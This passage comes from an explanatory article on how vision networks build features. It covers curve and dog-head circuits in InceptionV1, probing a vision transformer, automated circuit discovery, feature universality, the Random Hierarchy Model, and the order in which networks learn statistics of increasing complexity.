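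The team also measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's expected value, or average activation, which gives more weight to strong activations. If a unit gives 1 for ninety images and 50 for two others, the ninety contribute 90 to the total and the two contribute 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379. The remaining 45% is a lot for a curve detector, but when the team looked at the contributions from 3a, they found faint curves in many of the images without a "curve" label.

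Because drawings allow better control than photographs, the team drew curves with different angles and radii. The best of them raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The unit responded to a wide range of radii, and changes of colour made little difference. Straight edges produced only a partial response, in a narrow band of orientations. Sharp angles also produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded off the corner. When the team rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its activation gradually fell and the next detector's rose.

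The drawings also showed that the detector is fragile. Barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius changed the activation by several standard deviations. The team found the same problem in the second layer's edge detectors. The drawings varied only in angle and radius, and the team suspected that changes to individual pixels could affect the activation even more.

Olah and colleagues concede that such tests don't rule out that a rare second kind of image also activates the unit. There is also no agreed explanation for why curve detectors respond a little more strongly when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the marks around a clock face. The stronger response might help the network recognise such objects, or it might be a side effect of how the circuit computes curves.

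### A curve detector written by hand

Researchers can also test an account of a circuit by building the circuit from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used a small Python program to set a network's weights instead of training it. The network has hundreds of units in five layers and about 50,000 parameters. It combines edges into short line segments, line segments into lines and small curves, and these into larger curves. Because the units come in rotated copies, the program can reuse one pattern of weights at many angles.

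Cammarata and colleagues compared the artificial curve detectors with the original ones on drawn curves. The two sets had roughly the same activations over a range of radii and orientations, but the artificial detectors lacked the originals' tolerance of changes in colour and texture.

The experiment shows that the method the team read from the weights is enough to detect clean curves, but it doesn't rule out that the original circuit does more. The trained network also has many smaller weights leading to its curve detectors, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand what these do.

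### Other combinations of simple features

Some circuits detect the absence of a feature. One unit in layer 3a responds to black-and-white regions. Almost all of its large weights are negative connections from colour detectors. It is active unless one of these colours is present, so it roughly computes "not (colour 1 or colour 2 or ...)".

Other units in 3a respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and smooth areas on the other. The team had not expected these "high-low frequency detectors", but they make sense for photographs, where a sharp object often stands in front of a blurred background. In 3b, boundary detectors combine the outputs of these units with other cues, such as changes of colour. A boundary detector responds to a change in either direction, such as from fine detail to smooth or the reverse.

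Later layers also combine curves into more complex shapes. A circle detector has positive weights for curve detectors of every orientation, each at the position where that curve would lie on a circle. If the image rotates by the angle between neighbouring curve detectors, each detector's activation shifts to the next one. The weights are arranged in the same rotational pattern, so the weighted sum stays about the same. The network therefore builds a rotation-invariant unit from units that each respond to a particular orientation.

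By layer 4a, it is harder to tell whether a unit detects a shape or an object. One unit there seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other orientations. The photographs that activated it showed the tops of cups and pans viewed from an angle, so the unit is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions.

### Dog heads and invariance

ImageNet has about a hundred categories of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for dog features. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit in the network that detects dog heads facing left or right. The circuit has two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for each direction. Each pathway lowers the activations of the other, which sharpens the contrast between them. Later units add the outputs of both pathways and respond to a head facing either way. The team calls this "unioning over cases".

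A simplified version shows what the network gains from keeping the two cases separate. Suppose four earlier features have the value 1 if they are present and 0 if not: a snout on the left, a snout on the right, a neck on the left and a neck on the right. The circuit computes

```
left-facing  = max(0, snout on left  + neck on right − 1)
right-facing = max(0, snout on right + neck on left  − 1)
head         = left-facing + right-facing
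```

A simpler unit could add up all four features, subtract 1 and apply a ReLU. The two methods give different results when the parts are in the wrong arrangement:

| Image | Left-facing | Right-facing | Head, from two cases | Simpler unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Head facing right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two snouts and no neck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout and neck both on the left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

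Both methods respond the same way whichever direction the head faces, but only the two-case method depends on how the parts fit together. Mutual inhibition also prevents the head unit from responding to both cases at once. If all four features are present, both cases have the value 1, and subtracting each from the other reduces both to 0.

The actual circuit also depends on position. Units that detect a head with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. When the network combines the two pathways, the positive weights for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts end up in the same place. Features such as fur and eyes also connect more directly to the later head detectors, so the two pathways don't account for all of those detectors' activity.

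An intervention gives some evidence that the network uses these pathways. According to Olah, removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. A correlation between the detector's activation and right-facing heads couldn't by itself have shown that the network uses the detector.

Similar invariance appears in networks other than InceptionV1. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* reports that units in the fully connected layers of CNNs trained on object recognition come to respond similarly to left and right profiles of faces. Neurons in one of the macaque brain's face-selective areas do the same. Similar responses alone don't show whether those networks also use two separate pathways.

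### Cars

A car detector in layer 4c depends on how parts are arranged. According to Olah and colleagues, it responds to car windows in the upper part of its filter and wheels in the lower part. Because the filter's weights depend on position, wheels above windows would not have the same effect.

The network then spreads the car feature from one unit to several units in the next layer that respond mainly to other things, especially dogs. This is an example of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. Superposition makes circuits harder to trace. If one unit responds to five unrelated features and connects to another that also responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between features.

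### Boundaries and depth in a vision transformer

A vision transformer's attention weights change with the image, so researchers can't read a fixed grid of weights between patches as they can in a CNN. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) instead tested which properties of a scene a linear probe could recover from each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights trained to predict one property while the network stays fixed.

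The network was ViT-B/16, a 12-layer model trained with only image labels as supervision. For each 16 × 16 patch, one probe predicted whether an object boundary crossed it, and another predicted the patch's average distance from the camera. The boundary labels came from outlines that most human annotators agreed on, and the distances came from a dataset of indoor scenes. Sanghavi scored the boundary probe by average precision, which is 1 if the probe ranks every boundary patch above all non-boundary patches and about a third if it ranks patches at random. Layer 0 is the input to the first layer.

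| Layer | Average precision for boundaries | Average error in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 1.13 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.08 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.99 m |

In a network with random weights, average precision was about 0.60 in most layers and the lowest depth error was about 1.07 m. Training therefore added information about both properties, although much of it was gone by the last layer.

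Sanghavi concludes that boundaries peak at layer 5 and depth at layer 8, since depth depends on cues from the whole image. But the depth errors at layers 5 and 8 are equal to four decimal places, so the gap between the peaks is not firm evidence that boundaries come first. Probes with a hidden layer don't show this gap, as they did best at layers 6 and 7 for boundaries and at layer 6 for depth. The early layers give better evidence of an order. By layer 3, the boundary probe had made 96% of its eventual improvement and the depth probe only about 20%. The depth probe then improved sharply at layer 4, which suggests a delay of about one layer rather than three.

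Sanghavi also removed the direction that the depth probe reads. If *h* is a patch's activations and *w* is the probe's set of weights, scaled to length 1, the operation is

```
h′ = h − (h · w) w
```

This raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. At layer 5, the error rose from 0.875 m to 2.29 m. Removing random directions usually changed the error by less than 1%, but by about 9% at layer 0.

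The method almost guarantees the large effect. After the removal, *h′* · *w* is zero for every patch, so the probe makes the same prediction everywhere. A random direction among 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to *w*, so removing it hardly affects the probe. A new probe might recover depth from other directions, so the experiment can't show that all the information about depth lies in one direction. As Sanghavi acknowledges, it also doesn't show that the network uses depth to classify images.

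Another experiment swapped only the depth component between pairs of images with very different depths. After a swap at layer 1, 12% of the effect remained one layer later. After a swap at layer 8, 76% remained one layer later and 18% at layer 12. Sanghavi infers that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. Another possible reason for the decline is that each layer has its own probe, which may measure a different direction.

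### Finding circuits automatically

The OpenAI team expected to spend a week on the ten curve detectors and spent months. For larger networks, researchers have therefore tried to automate the search. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from one image and select the units whose activation is in the top 1% of their activations across a set of images. From each of these units, a program follows connections to the next layer, using two scores:

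```
sensitivity = max(0, target activation − target activation with source at 0)
overlap     = shared top images / top images of the source
```

The program divides the sensitivity by its total over all target units. A high value means the target unit depends strongly on the source unit for this image. The overlap shows whether the two units tend to respond to the same images. If three of the source's top ten images are also among the target's top ten, the overlap is 0.3. The program keeps a connection if both the normalized sensitivity and the overlap are high enough, then repeats the process from the target unit until it finds no more connections.

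For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet50, a widely used CNN. Kwon and colleagues interpreted three of them as representing sky, flags and a clock. In a circuit for a peacock photograph, the early units responded to broad areas of blue, later ones to blue scales and textures, and the last to blue patterns on decorative objects. In a vision transformer, one circuit's early units responded to round patterns and its later ones to round objects such as tomatoes.

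To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues switched off the circuits' units for 100 random ImageNet images and measured the logit, the class score before the softmax. In ResNet50, the average logit fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Switching off the same number of random units reduced it only to 15.66, and switching off units outside the circuits reduced it to 16.12. The pattern was similar in three other CNNs, though the drop was smaller in MobileNetV3, from 17.34 to 12.95.

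These results show that the circuits contain units that matter for classifying the image, but they are weaker evidence that each circuit represents the concept people see in it. The search starts from unusually active units, so we would expect removing them to do more damage than removing random ones. Thirty-three people rated the circuits' relevance to the image at an average of 3.65 out of 5. Kwon and colleagues suggest that this score was lower than the others because some circuits represent the background.

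An experiment on one misclassified image comes closer to testing an individual circuit. ResNet50 had classified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit whose top images resembled soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, and so did amplifying a circuit for features of the dog.

The method also ignores connections through which one unit lowers another's activation, because it sets negative sensitivities to zero. Applied to InceptionV1, it could find the small curves that contribute to a curve detector but not the opposing curves that remove its echoes. It switches off one source unit at a time, so it may also miss effects that depend on several units together.

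### How stable the circuits are

Many automated methods define a concept with a set of images, so replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with different ones may change the circuit that the method finds. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find the parts of a circuit that stay the same when the images change.

Their program makes many smaller versions of the image set by deleting each image with probability *p*. It runs an existing circuit-finding method on each version and counts how often a given unit appears in the circuit. If the share is above a threshold τ, the unit goes into the final circuit. If it is below 1 − τ, the unit stays out. Between these values, the program makes no decision and leaves the unit out of the circuit. Anani and colleagues prove that the decisions are stable, with a chosen level of statistical confidence, for up to *r*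 insertions, deletions or replacements of images, where

```
r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋
```

The brackets mean rounding down. If the program deletes all *r* changed images from a smaller set, the changes can't affect that set's vote. This happens with probability *p*ʳ, so the changes can alter a unit's share of the votes by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. A unit that starts above τ keeps a majority if τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) is at least one half, which gives the formula. With τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, *r* is 5. With *p* = 0.5, it is 0, so the program must delete most of the images each time for the guarantee to be useful.

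Anani and colleagues tested the method on two CNNs and a vision transformer. On images that differed from those used to find the circuits, the certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer units. In a circuit for the African crocodile, the method kept a unit for teeth and rejected one for birds. But a stable circuit can still include units that don't belong to the concept. If nearly all the crocodile photographs contain water, a unit for water could pass the test too. A stable circuit also may not be the only possible explanation of the network's behaviour.

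### Which features recur across networks

If different networks build the same features, findings about InceptionV1 may also apply to other models. Olah and colleagues set a demanding standard for showing that networks share features. Researchers would first have to show that two networks have the same feature, not just correlated ones, since a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would often respond to the same photographs. They would then have to show that similar weights connect the corresponding features from layer to layer.

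The team didn't claim to have met this standard. It found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a version of ResNet, as well as in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, but described this evidence as anecdotal. In another experiment, Olah and colleagues trained a network in which half the units had to come in 16 rotated copies. The network developed curve, boundary and fur detectors like those of InceptionV1, although its accuracy was very poor.

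Later work compares many models automatically, but defines a shared feature in different ways. *SPARC* (2025) describes two earlier approaches. Rosetta Neurons, from Dravid and colleagues, are individual units in different vision models that respond to the same visual patterns. A universal sparse autoencoder learns one dictionary of directions and uses it to reconstruct the activations of several models. Under this approach, a feature is shared if the same dictionary entry helps reconstruct activations from more than one model, even if no single unit in any of them represents it.

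*SPARC* imposes a stricter condition. For a given input, its autoencoder must use the same dictionary entries for every model, and must also learn to reconstruct one model's activations from another's. This makes the models easier to compare, but the shared entries are partly a product of the method, so sharing alone isn't evidence that the models had developed the same features. That evidence has to come from how well the entries reconstruct each model's activations and from what the entries respond to.

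*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares whole sets of features rather than matching them one by one. It measures whether two models place the same items close together. If an image's ten nearest neighbours in one model include four of its ten nearest neighbours in the other, the overlap for that image is 0.4. Using a separate sparse autoencoder for each model generally increased this overlap, especially between models trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text, but reduced it between some image models trained with text. A high overlap means that both models represent the same items as similar, but it doesn't identify the features responsible.

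The broadest comparison, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), covers 162 vision models. It breaks each model's representation of images into 50 dimensions and scores each dimension by how consistently it reappears in the other models. It compares dimensions rather than individual units because units have no fixed counterparts in other networks. The dimensions that recurred most were easier to interpret and more related to concepts, such as object categories, while those specific to one model were more related to visual properties such as colour.

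The study compares dimensions of each model's overall representation rather than its first-layer filters, so its result is consistent with edge and colour detectors being among the features that networks most reliably share. Models may share these detectors and broad object categories but differ in other visual properties they represent. When a dimension recurs across models, the models respond to images in a similar way, though they may compute the response through different circuits.

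## Why training produces a hierarchy and in what order it is learned

InceptionV1 builds curves from edges and dog heads from snouts and necks, but its training loss depends only on the final label. A program could classify images without any such steps, for example by finding the most similar training image and copying its label, but it would need a very large number of images. Among *P* examples in *d* dimensions, the distance from a new image to its nearest neighbour shrinks only as *P*^(−1/*d*). *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that ImageNet's photographs vary in about 50 effective dimensions, far fewer than they have pixels. Halving the distance to the nearest neighbour would then take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many images. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. Since networks learn from about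 a million photographs, the relation between pixels and labels must have some structure that makes it easier to learn.

One possible explanation is that images are made of parts, which are themselves made of smaller parts. A picture of a dog contains a face and a body, the face contains ears and eyes, and an ear consists of edges. Cagnetta and colleagues devised the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks whose structure is known exactly, to find out how much such a structure helps.

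### The Random Hierarchy Model

The model generates each example from the top down, beginning with a class label. A production rule replaces the label with a group of *s* high-level features. Further rules replace each of these with a group of *s* features from the level below, and so on for *L* levels. The features at the bottom form the input, a string of *d* = *s*^*L* symbols. These symbols correspond to something like edges rather than pixels, so the input is roughly comparable to the output of a CNN's first layer.

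Every label and every feature has *m* rules, and the program picks one at random each time. The *m* groups that can stand for the same feature are called synonyms. For example, a pointed ear and a floppy ear might be synonyms for "ear". No two features share a group, so the input always determines the label. The rules are random but stay fixed for the whole task. The network receives the bottom symbols and the labels, but not the rules or the features in between.

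Here is a small task with two classes, two levels, groups of two and two synonyms for everything:

```
class 1 → PQ or RP        P → ab or ca
class 2 → QP or RQ        Q → bb or ac
                          R → ba or cc
```

Class 1 can become PQ, P can become ab and Q can become ac, which gives the input abac. The task has 16 possible inputs, eight in each class.

In general, generating an example takes one choice of rule at the top, *s* choices at the next level, *s*² at the one after that, and so on. This adds up to (*d* − 1)/(*s* − 1) choices with *m* options each. With *n*_c classes, the number of possible examples is therefore

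```
n_c · m^((d−1)/(s−1))
```

For the small task, this is 2 × 2³ = 16. With ten classes, ten synonyms, groups of two and three levels, the input has eight symbols and there are seven choices, so the number of possible examples is 10 × 10⁷, or 100 million. Cagnetta and colleagues found that a deep network needs only about

```
n_c · m^L
```

training examples, which is 10 × 10³ = 10,000 in this case. A fourth level would raise the number of possible examples to 10¹⁶, but the number needed for training only to about 100,000.

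The derivation of the second formula assumes that *m* is large, so 10,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the formula means little for the small task with *m* = 2. In experiments, the number of examples that CNNs needed followed the formula closely when their filters had the same width as the groups. Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when the test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing. Deep fully connected networks needed about *s*^*L* times as many examples as these CNNs, which would be 8 times as many here.

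A simpler regularity in the inputs doesn't explain the low number. If each level in the larger task has a vocabulary of ten symbols, all 100 million possible strings are valid inputs. Two inputs that differ by a single symbol can also belong to different classes.

### How the labels identify synonyms

The small task shows how a network can find intermediate features without labels for them. We can count how often each pair of letters occurs at the start of an input in each class:

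| First pair | Inputs in class 1 | Inputs in class 2 | Stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 2 | 0 | P |
| ca | 2 | 0 | P |
| bb | 0 | 2 | Q |
| ac | 0 | 2 | Q |
| ba | 2 | 2 | R |
| cc | 2 | 2 | R |

Synonyms have the same counts, because the class affects only how often P occurs, and P then becomes ab or ca with equal probability. Grouping the pairs with equal counts therefore recovers P, Q and R. Rewriting every input in these symbols, so that abac becomes PQ, turns the 16 strings of four letters into four strings of two. Repeating the procedure gives the class. Single letters are less informative than pairs. For example, an input that starts with "a" is equally likely to belong to either class.

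In a larger task, the counts come from a limited training set, so chance differences can hide the real ones. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the size of both, relative to the average count:

```
real differences   ≈ √(m·v / m^L)
chance differences ≈ √(n_c·m·v / P)
```

Here *v* is the size of the vocabulary and *P* the number of training examples. In the task with ten classes and a vocabulary of ten, the real differences are about 0.32. The chance differences are about 1 with 1,000 examples, 0.32 with 10,000 and 0.1 with 100,000. The real and chance differences are equal when *P* = *n*_c·*m*^*L*, which is the number of examples deep networks needed in the experiments.

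Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that receives one group of symbols. In the first training step, the change in each group's weights depends only on how often the group occurs in each class. With enough examples, synonyms get nearly the same change and so produce nearly the same activations. An algorithm that compares groups by their counts in all classes at once, and clusters them after each step, needs fewer examples, about √*n*_c·*m*^*L*, or 3,200 instead of 10,000. Cagnetta and colleagues left open whether ordinary training can do as well.

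The lowest level needs the most data, so a training set large enough for it is large enough for all the others. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) points out that once a network has merged the lowest synonyms, the remaining task has only *L* − 1 levels. In the example, that task needs about 1,000 samples, and the training set already has 10,000.

### Measuring whether a network merges synonyms

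To test whether trained networks work this way, Cagnetta and colleagues defined a synonymic sensitivity for each layer *k* and level *l*:

```
             average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(x′)‖²
S(k, l)  =  ────────────────────────────────
             average of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(y)‖²
```

Here *f*_k(*x*) is the set of activations in layer *k* for the input *x*, *x*′ is a copy of *x* with every group at level *l* replaced by a random synonym, and *y* is an unrelated input. A value of 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the activations as much as replacing the whole input, and 0 means that swapping synonyms does not change them.

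As the training set grew, the sensitivity of the second layer fell along an S-shaped curve, and the test error fell with it. When Cagnetta and colleagues divided the number of examples by *n*_c·*m*^*L*, the curves for tasks of different sizes coincided. Invariance to the lowest-level synonyms appeared from the second layer onwards, invariance to the next level's synonyms from the third layer, and so on, all at about the same training-set size.

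The dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 has a similar form. In the model's terms, left-facing and right-facing heads are synonyms, and later units respond similarly to both.

### When no hierarchy forms

Neither depth nor the structure of the data is enough by itself. Two-layer fully connected networks learned the task only when trained on a large fraction of all possible inputs, and the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to that total.

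A deep network with the right layers also fails to build a hierarchy of features if training leaves its inner features almost unchanged. This happens in the "lazy" regime, where a network is very wide and its initial weights are scaled so that tiny changes to each weight are enough to fit the training data. The network then acts like a kernel machine with a fixed measure of similarity. Cagnetta and colleagues compared lazy CNNs with CNNs in the feature-learning regime, where the inner activations do change, using architectures that matched the task. With few examples, their test errors were about the same, since a fixed measure of similarity can also use local correlations with the label. But the lazy networks couldn't build further levels on these correlations, and their error remained well above zero even when the training set contained nearly all possible inputs.

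In a third experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the hierarchy but chose the rules so that each group was equally common in all classes. Deep CNNs did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when the vocabulary had more than two symbols. The simplest task of this kind is parity, in which the label indicates whether the number of ones in a string is odd or even. Seeing only part of the string doesn't help predict the label, so a network has nothing from which to learn the first intermediate feature.

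### A proof for layer-by-layer training

*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn such tasks efficiently. Earlier results for deep networks rested on experiments and approximate arguments. In the proof, gradient descent trains one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input. Each layer learns to predict the class label directly from the first group of symbols at its level, and its weights then stay fixed while the next layer trains.

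The trained layer estimates the probability of every class for each group. In the small task, the estimates would be (1, 0) for ab and ca, (0, 1) for bb and ac, and (½, ½) for ba and cc. Two groups get the same vector exactly when they are synonyms, so the vectors can take the place of the symbols P, Q and R, which the network doesn't recover. The filter then applies the same grouping at every position in the input.

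The estimates are never exact, and small errors could grow from layer to layer. To prevent this, each layer starts with a fixed nonlinear step that makes almost equal vectors almost identical and clearly different vectors nearly perpendicular. Ren and colleagues prove that the errors then stay under control through all *L* layers.

They give three conditions under which this approach works:

- The label must correlate with the lower-level parts of the input, so that the first layers can learn something before the later ones have learned anything. Parity fails this condition.
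- The signal from the label must be clean, meaning that a lower layer doesn't overfit to parts of the task that belong to higher levels. Later training couldn't correct such an error, since the lower layer's weights no longer change.
- The lower-level features must be weakly identifiable. A layer that fits the label well must also have learned features that later layers can use, although these needn't be the original ones.

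These conditions are sufficient, but Ren and colleagues don't claim that they are necessary.

The conjecture is that the number of training examples needed grows as *m*^*L* for deep networks and as *m*^(*s*^*L*) for shallow ones. With *m* = 10, *s* = 2 and *L* = 3, a deep network would need 1,000 examples and a shallow one 100 million, leaving aside the number of classes. The theorem by Ren and colleagues proves the first part, that a deep network can learn from roughly *m*^*L* examples. Only the experiments and approximate arguments support the second part, that shallow networks need exponentially more.

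The proof's setting is also simpler than ordinary training. The group size is built into the architecture, and each layer trains on the first group only. AlexNet and InceptionV1 adjust all their layers at once, so the lower layers can keep changing in response to the higher ones. The proof shows that labels can be enough to train a hierarchy from the bottom up, but not that these networks learned theirs that way.

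### How well real images fit the model

In the original model, every symbol has a fixed position, but an image of a dog keeps its label if the ears are slightly further apart. Tomasini and Wyart added blank positions to allow for this. Each symbol sits in a small block with *s*₀ blanks and can move within it without changing the label. With one blank per symbol at each level, the eight input symbols are spread over 64 positions, leaving 56 blank. CNNs then needed about (*s*₀ + 1)² = 4 times as many examples as without blanks. For networks with local filters but no shared weights, the factor was (*s*₀ + 1)^*L* = 8.

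The networks became insensitive to small shifts and to synonyms at the same training-set size. This happens because all the shifted versions of a group have the same correlation with the label, just as its synonyms do, so the networks learn to merge them in the same way.

Experiments on photographs support part of this account. Among common architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, those less sensitive to slight smooth distortions have lower test errors. Their sensitivity also falls as the training set grows. But when Tomasini and Wyart published, they had no way to measure insensitivity to synonyms in photographs. They suggested using image generators to build such a test, which has to change what an object is made of without changing the object.

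Cagnetta and colleagues also tried to predict how many examples CIFAR-10 requires. With ten classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000, which is comparable to what a modern CNN needs. This match is weak evidence for the model, since nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10. With four levels instead of three and 15 synonyms, the prediction would be about 500,000, ten times the size of the training set.

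Several of the model's assumptions don't hold for photographs. It assumes that all synonyms are equally common, but some views of a dog are much more common than others. It also assumes that no group is ambiguous, though a round shape can be a wheel or a clock, and that every object has the same number of parts at every level, though in photographs one object often hides part of another. Cagnetta and colleagues propose adding unequal frequencies and errors in the rules. The model gives a plausible reason why intermediate features make images learnable, but its numbers don't apply to ImageNet.

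### Simple statistics first

The experiments with the Random Hierarchy Model vary the size of the training set, so they don't show what a network learns first during a single training run. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt studied this order in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022), using three artificial copies of CIFAR-10. In the crudest copy, the images of each class came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real photographs of that class. The second copy came from image generators, one for each class, and the third from a diffusion model, a kind of generator that produced more realistic images.

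Refinetti and colleagues trained ResNet18, a CNN, on each copy and on the real photographs, always from the same initial weights, and tested it on real photographs. The network trained on Gaussian images did as well as the one trained on photographs for about 50 steps. The network trained on the second copy kept up for about 1,000 steps, and the one trained on the third for about 2,000. During the first 50 steps, which cover only about an eighth of the training set, nothing in the photographs beyond the mean and covariance of each class visibly affected accuracy. This resembles the early Gaussian phase when a network learns first-layer filters.

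Refinetti and colleagues worked out why a single unit trained to separate two classes learns simpler statistics first. Its weights initially align with the difference between the classes' average images, then adjust for the covariance within each class. Suppose the averages differ by 1 in each of two pixels and, within each class, the pixels are uncorrelated and have variances of 1 and 4. The unit first gives both pixels equal weight, then reduces the second pixel's weight to a quarter of the first's, because a difference in a noisier pixel is less reliable. Higher-order statistics affect the weights only after that.

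The boundary between the classes remains a straight line throughout training. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* stresses that the unit uses increasingly complex statistics without learning increasingly complex functions.

 

According to that 2025 paper, the higher-order statistics still improve the unit's classifications. Deep networks can't be analysed as exactly, but Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in several CNNs and in a vision transformer. They also found it in a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, so random initial weights can't be the only cause. They didn't test for this order on ImageNet itself, which would have required an image generator for each of its 1,000 classes.

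In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real photographs and testing them on altered ones. In one test, they shifted the images of one CIFAR-10 class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class, while changing each image as little as possible. A network that recognises the original object should almost never choose the other class. But after about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, a CNN called ConvNeXt V2 chose it for more than 40% of the altered images. Random guessing would choose it 10% of the time.

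In another test, Belrose and colleagues generated images that kept only the simple statistics of a class and were otherwise as random as possible. For CIFAR-10, these images look nothing like birds or trucks to a person. Early in training, networks classified many of them correctly, and on some datasets a few networks did better on images with independent random pixels than on real photographs. Later, accuracy on such images fell, often below chance. The simple statistics were no longer enough to produce the right answer, so the networks had not simply added complex statistics to them. Network size made little difference.

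Belrose and colleagues offer a partial explanation, based on intuition rather than proof, for why networks learn low-order statistics first. They write the average loss as a sum of terms, one for each order of statistics. The term of order *n* has a factor of 1/*n*!, which is 1/2 for the second order and 1/24 for the fourth. In an untrained network, the low-order terms should therefore dominate, and gradient descent should reduce the loss most by fitting them.

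*Position* (2026) suggests that networks may instead learn the most frequent patterns first, and that in natural data these may happen to have simple statistics. The experiments with CIFAR-10 can't separate the two explanations, because they don't vary a pattern's frequency independently of its complexity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that controlled changes to the training data would give the strongest evidence about such effects, but that researchers seldom make them at a realistic scale because of the cost.

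Two other recent papers extend the finding. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separates the two kinds of statistics by breaking images into waves, since pairwise correlations depend on the waves' strengths but not on how they line up. It then swaps the alignment between classes to test which kind a classifier depends on. *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models* (2026) finds the same order of learning in networks that remove noise from images, so the order isn't specific to training on labels.

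### Feature complexity in an ImageNet model

These experiments show which statistics affect a network's answers, but not which features the network contains. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) examined the features directly in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They trained ResNet50 for 90 passes through ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features from its second-to-last layer. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activations, and there are about five times as many features as units.

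Their measure of complexity depends on how early in the network a feature becomes available. For each layer, they calculated how much a linear probe can learn about the feature's final value from that layer's activations. The complexity score is

```
K = 1 − (average over layers of the information available to the probe)
```

Suppose a network has four layers and the information ranges from 0 to 1. A colour feature with 0.9 in every layer has a complexity of 0.1. A whisker feature with 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9 in successive layers has a complexity of 0.75. The score must count only the information a linear probe can extract. The network computes its features from the pixels, so without this restriction the pixels would contain all the information about every feature, and the score wouldn't distinguish simple features from complex ones.

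The simplest features included lines, blurred backgrounds, colours (such as those of sky and grass) and, less predictably, watermarks. Trademarks and parts of people were in the middle of the range. Ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. The high complexity of curves is surprising because InceptionV1 detects them in its early layers. But the score applies to directions in a late layer, and these directions may respond to something more specific than the early curve detectors do.

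Simple and complex features also take different routes through the network. ResNet50 has residual connections, which carry a block's input past the block and add it to the block's output. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. From the third block onwards, the residual connections carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features developed gradually, through both the residual connections and the computations within the blocks.

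To find out when features arise, Fel and colleagues measured how well a linear probe could recover each feature of the finished network from the second-to-last layer after every pass through the training data. Complex features tended to become available later. The correlation between complexity and lateness was nearly 0.5, so complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. Because the method tracks only features present in the finished network, it misses any that formed early and later disappeared.

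The Random Hierarchy Model is compatible with this order, even though all its levels become learnable at the same training-set size. A network with enough data to learn every level may still have to learn the lower features before it can combine them.

### Complex features matter less on average

Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to a class score. After the first pass through the data, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, simple features dominated the network's decisions and complex ones tended to be less important. But the average may understate the role of rare features. For example, a feature for insect legs could decide the label of every beetle and still contribute little on average across the whole dataset.

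The most important features also became simpler during training. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features after each pass through the training data. The average complexity of the whole set rose quickly and then levelled off, but that of the most important 1% fell, which means that these features became available in earlier layers. The researchers compare this to sedimentation and suggest that the network develops shorter computations for the features it uses most.

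The complexity score may exaggerate this effect. It assumes that every layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge is false early in training. An early layer might contain a feature in a form that the probe can't read, and later training might only change that form. The results also come from one network and one method of extracting features.

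In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) proved that early in training, the features of two-layer networks with small initial weights cluster around a few directions. They also showed that the preference for simple features grows stronger later in training when the data has an XOR-like pattern (one or the other, but not both). They suggest that features from the middle of training may therefore be more useful for new kinds of images, and their experiments on image data support this.

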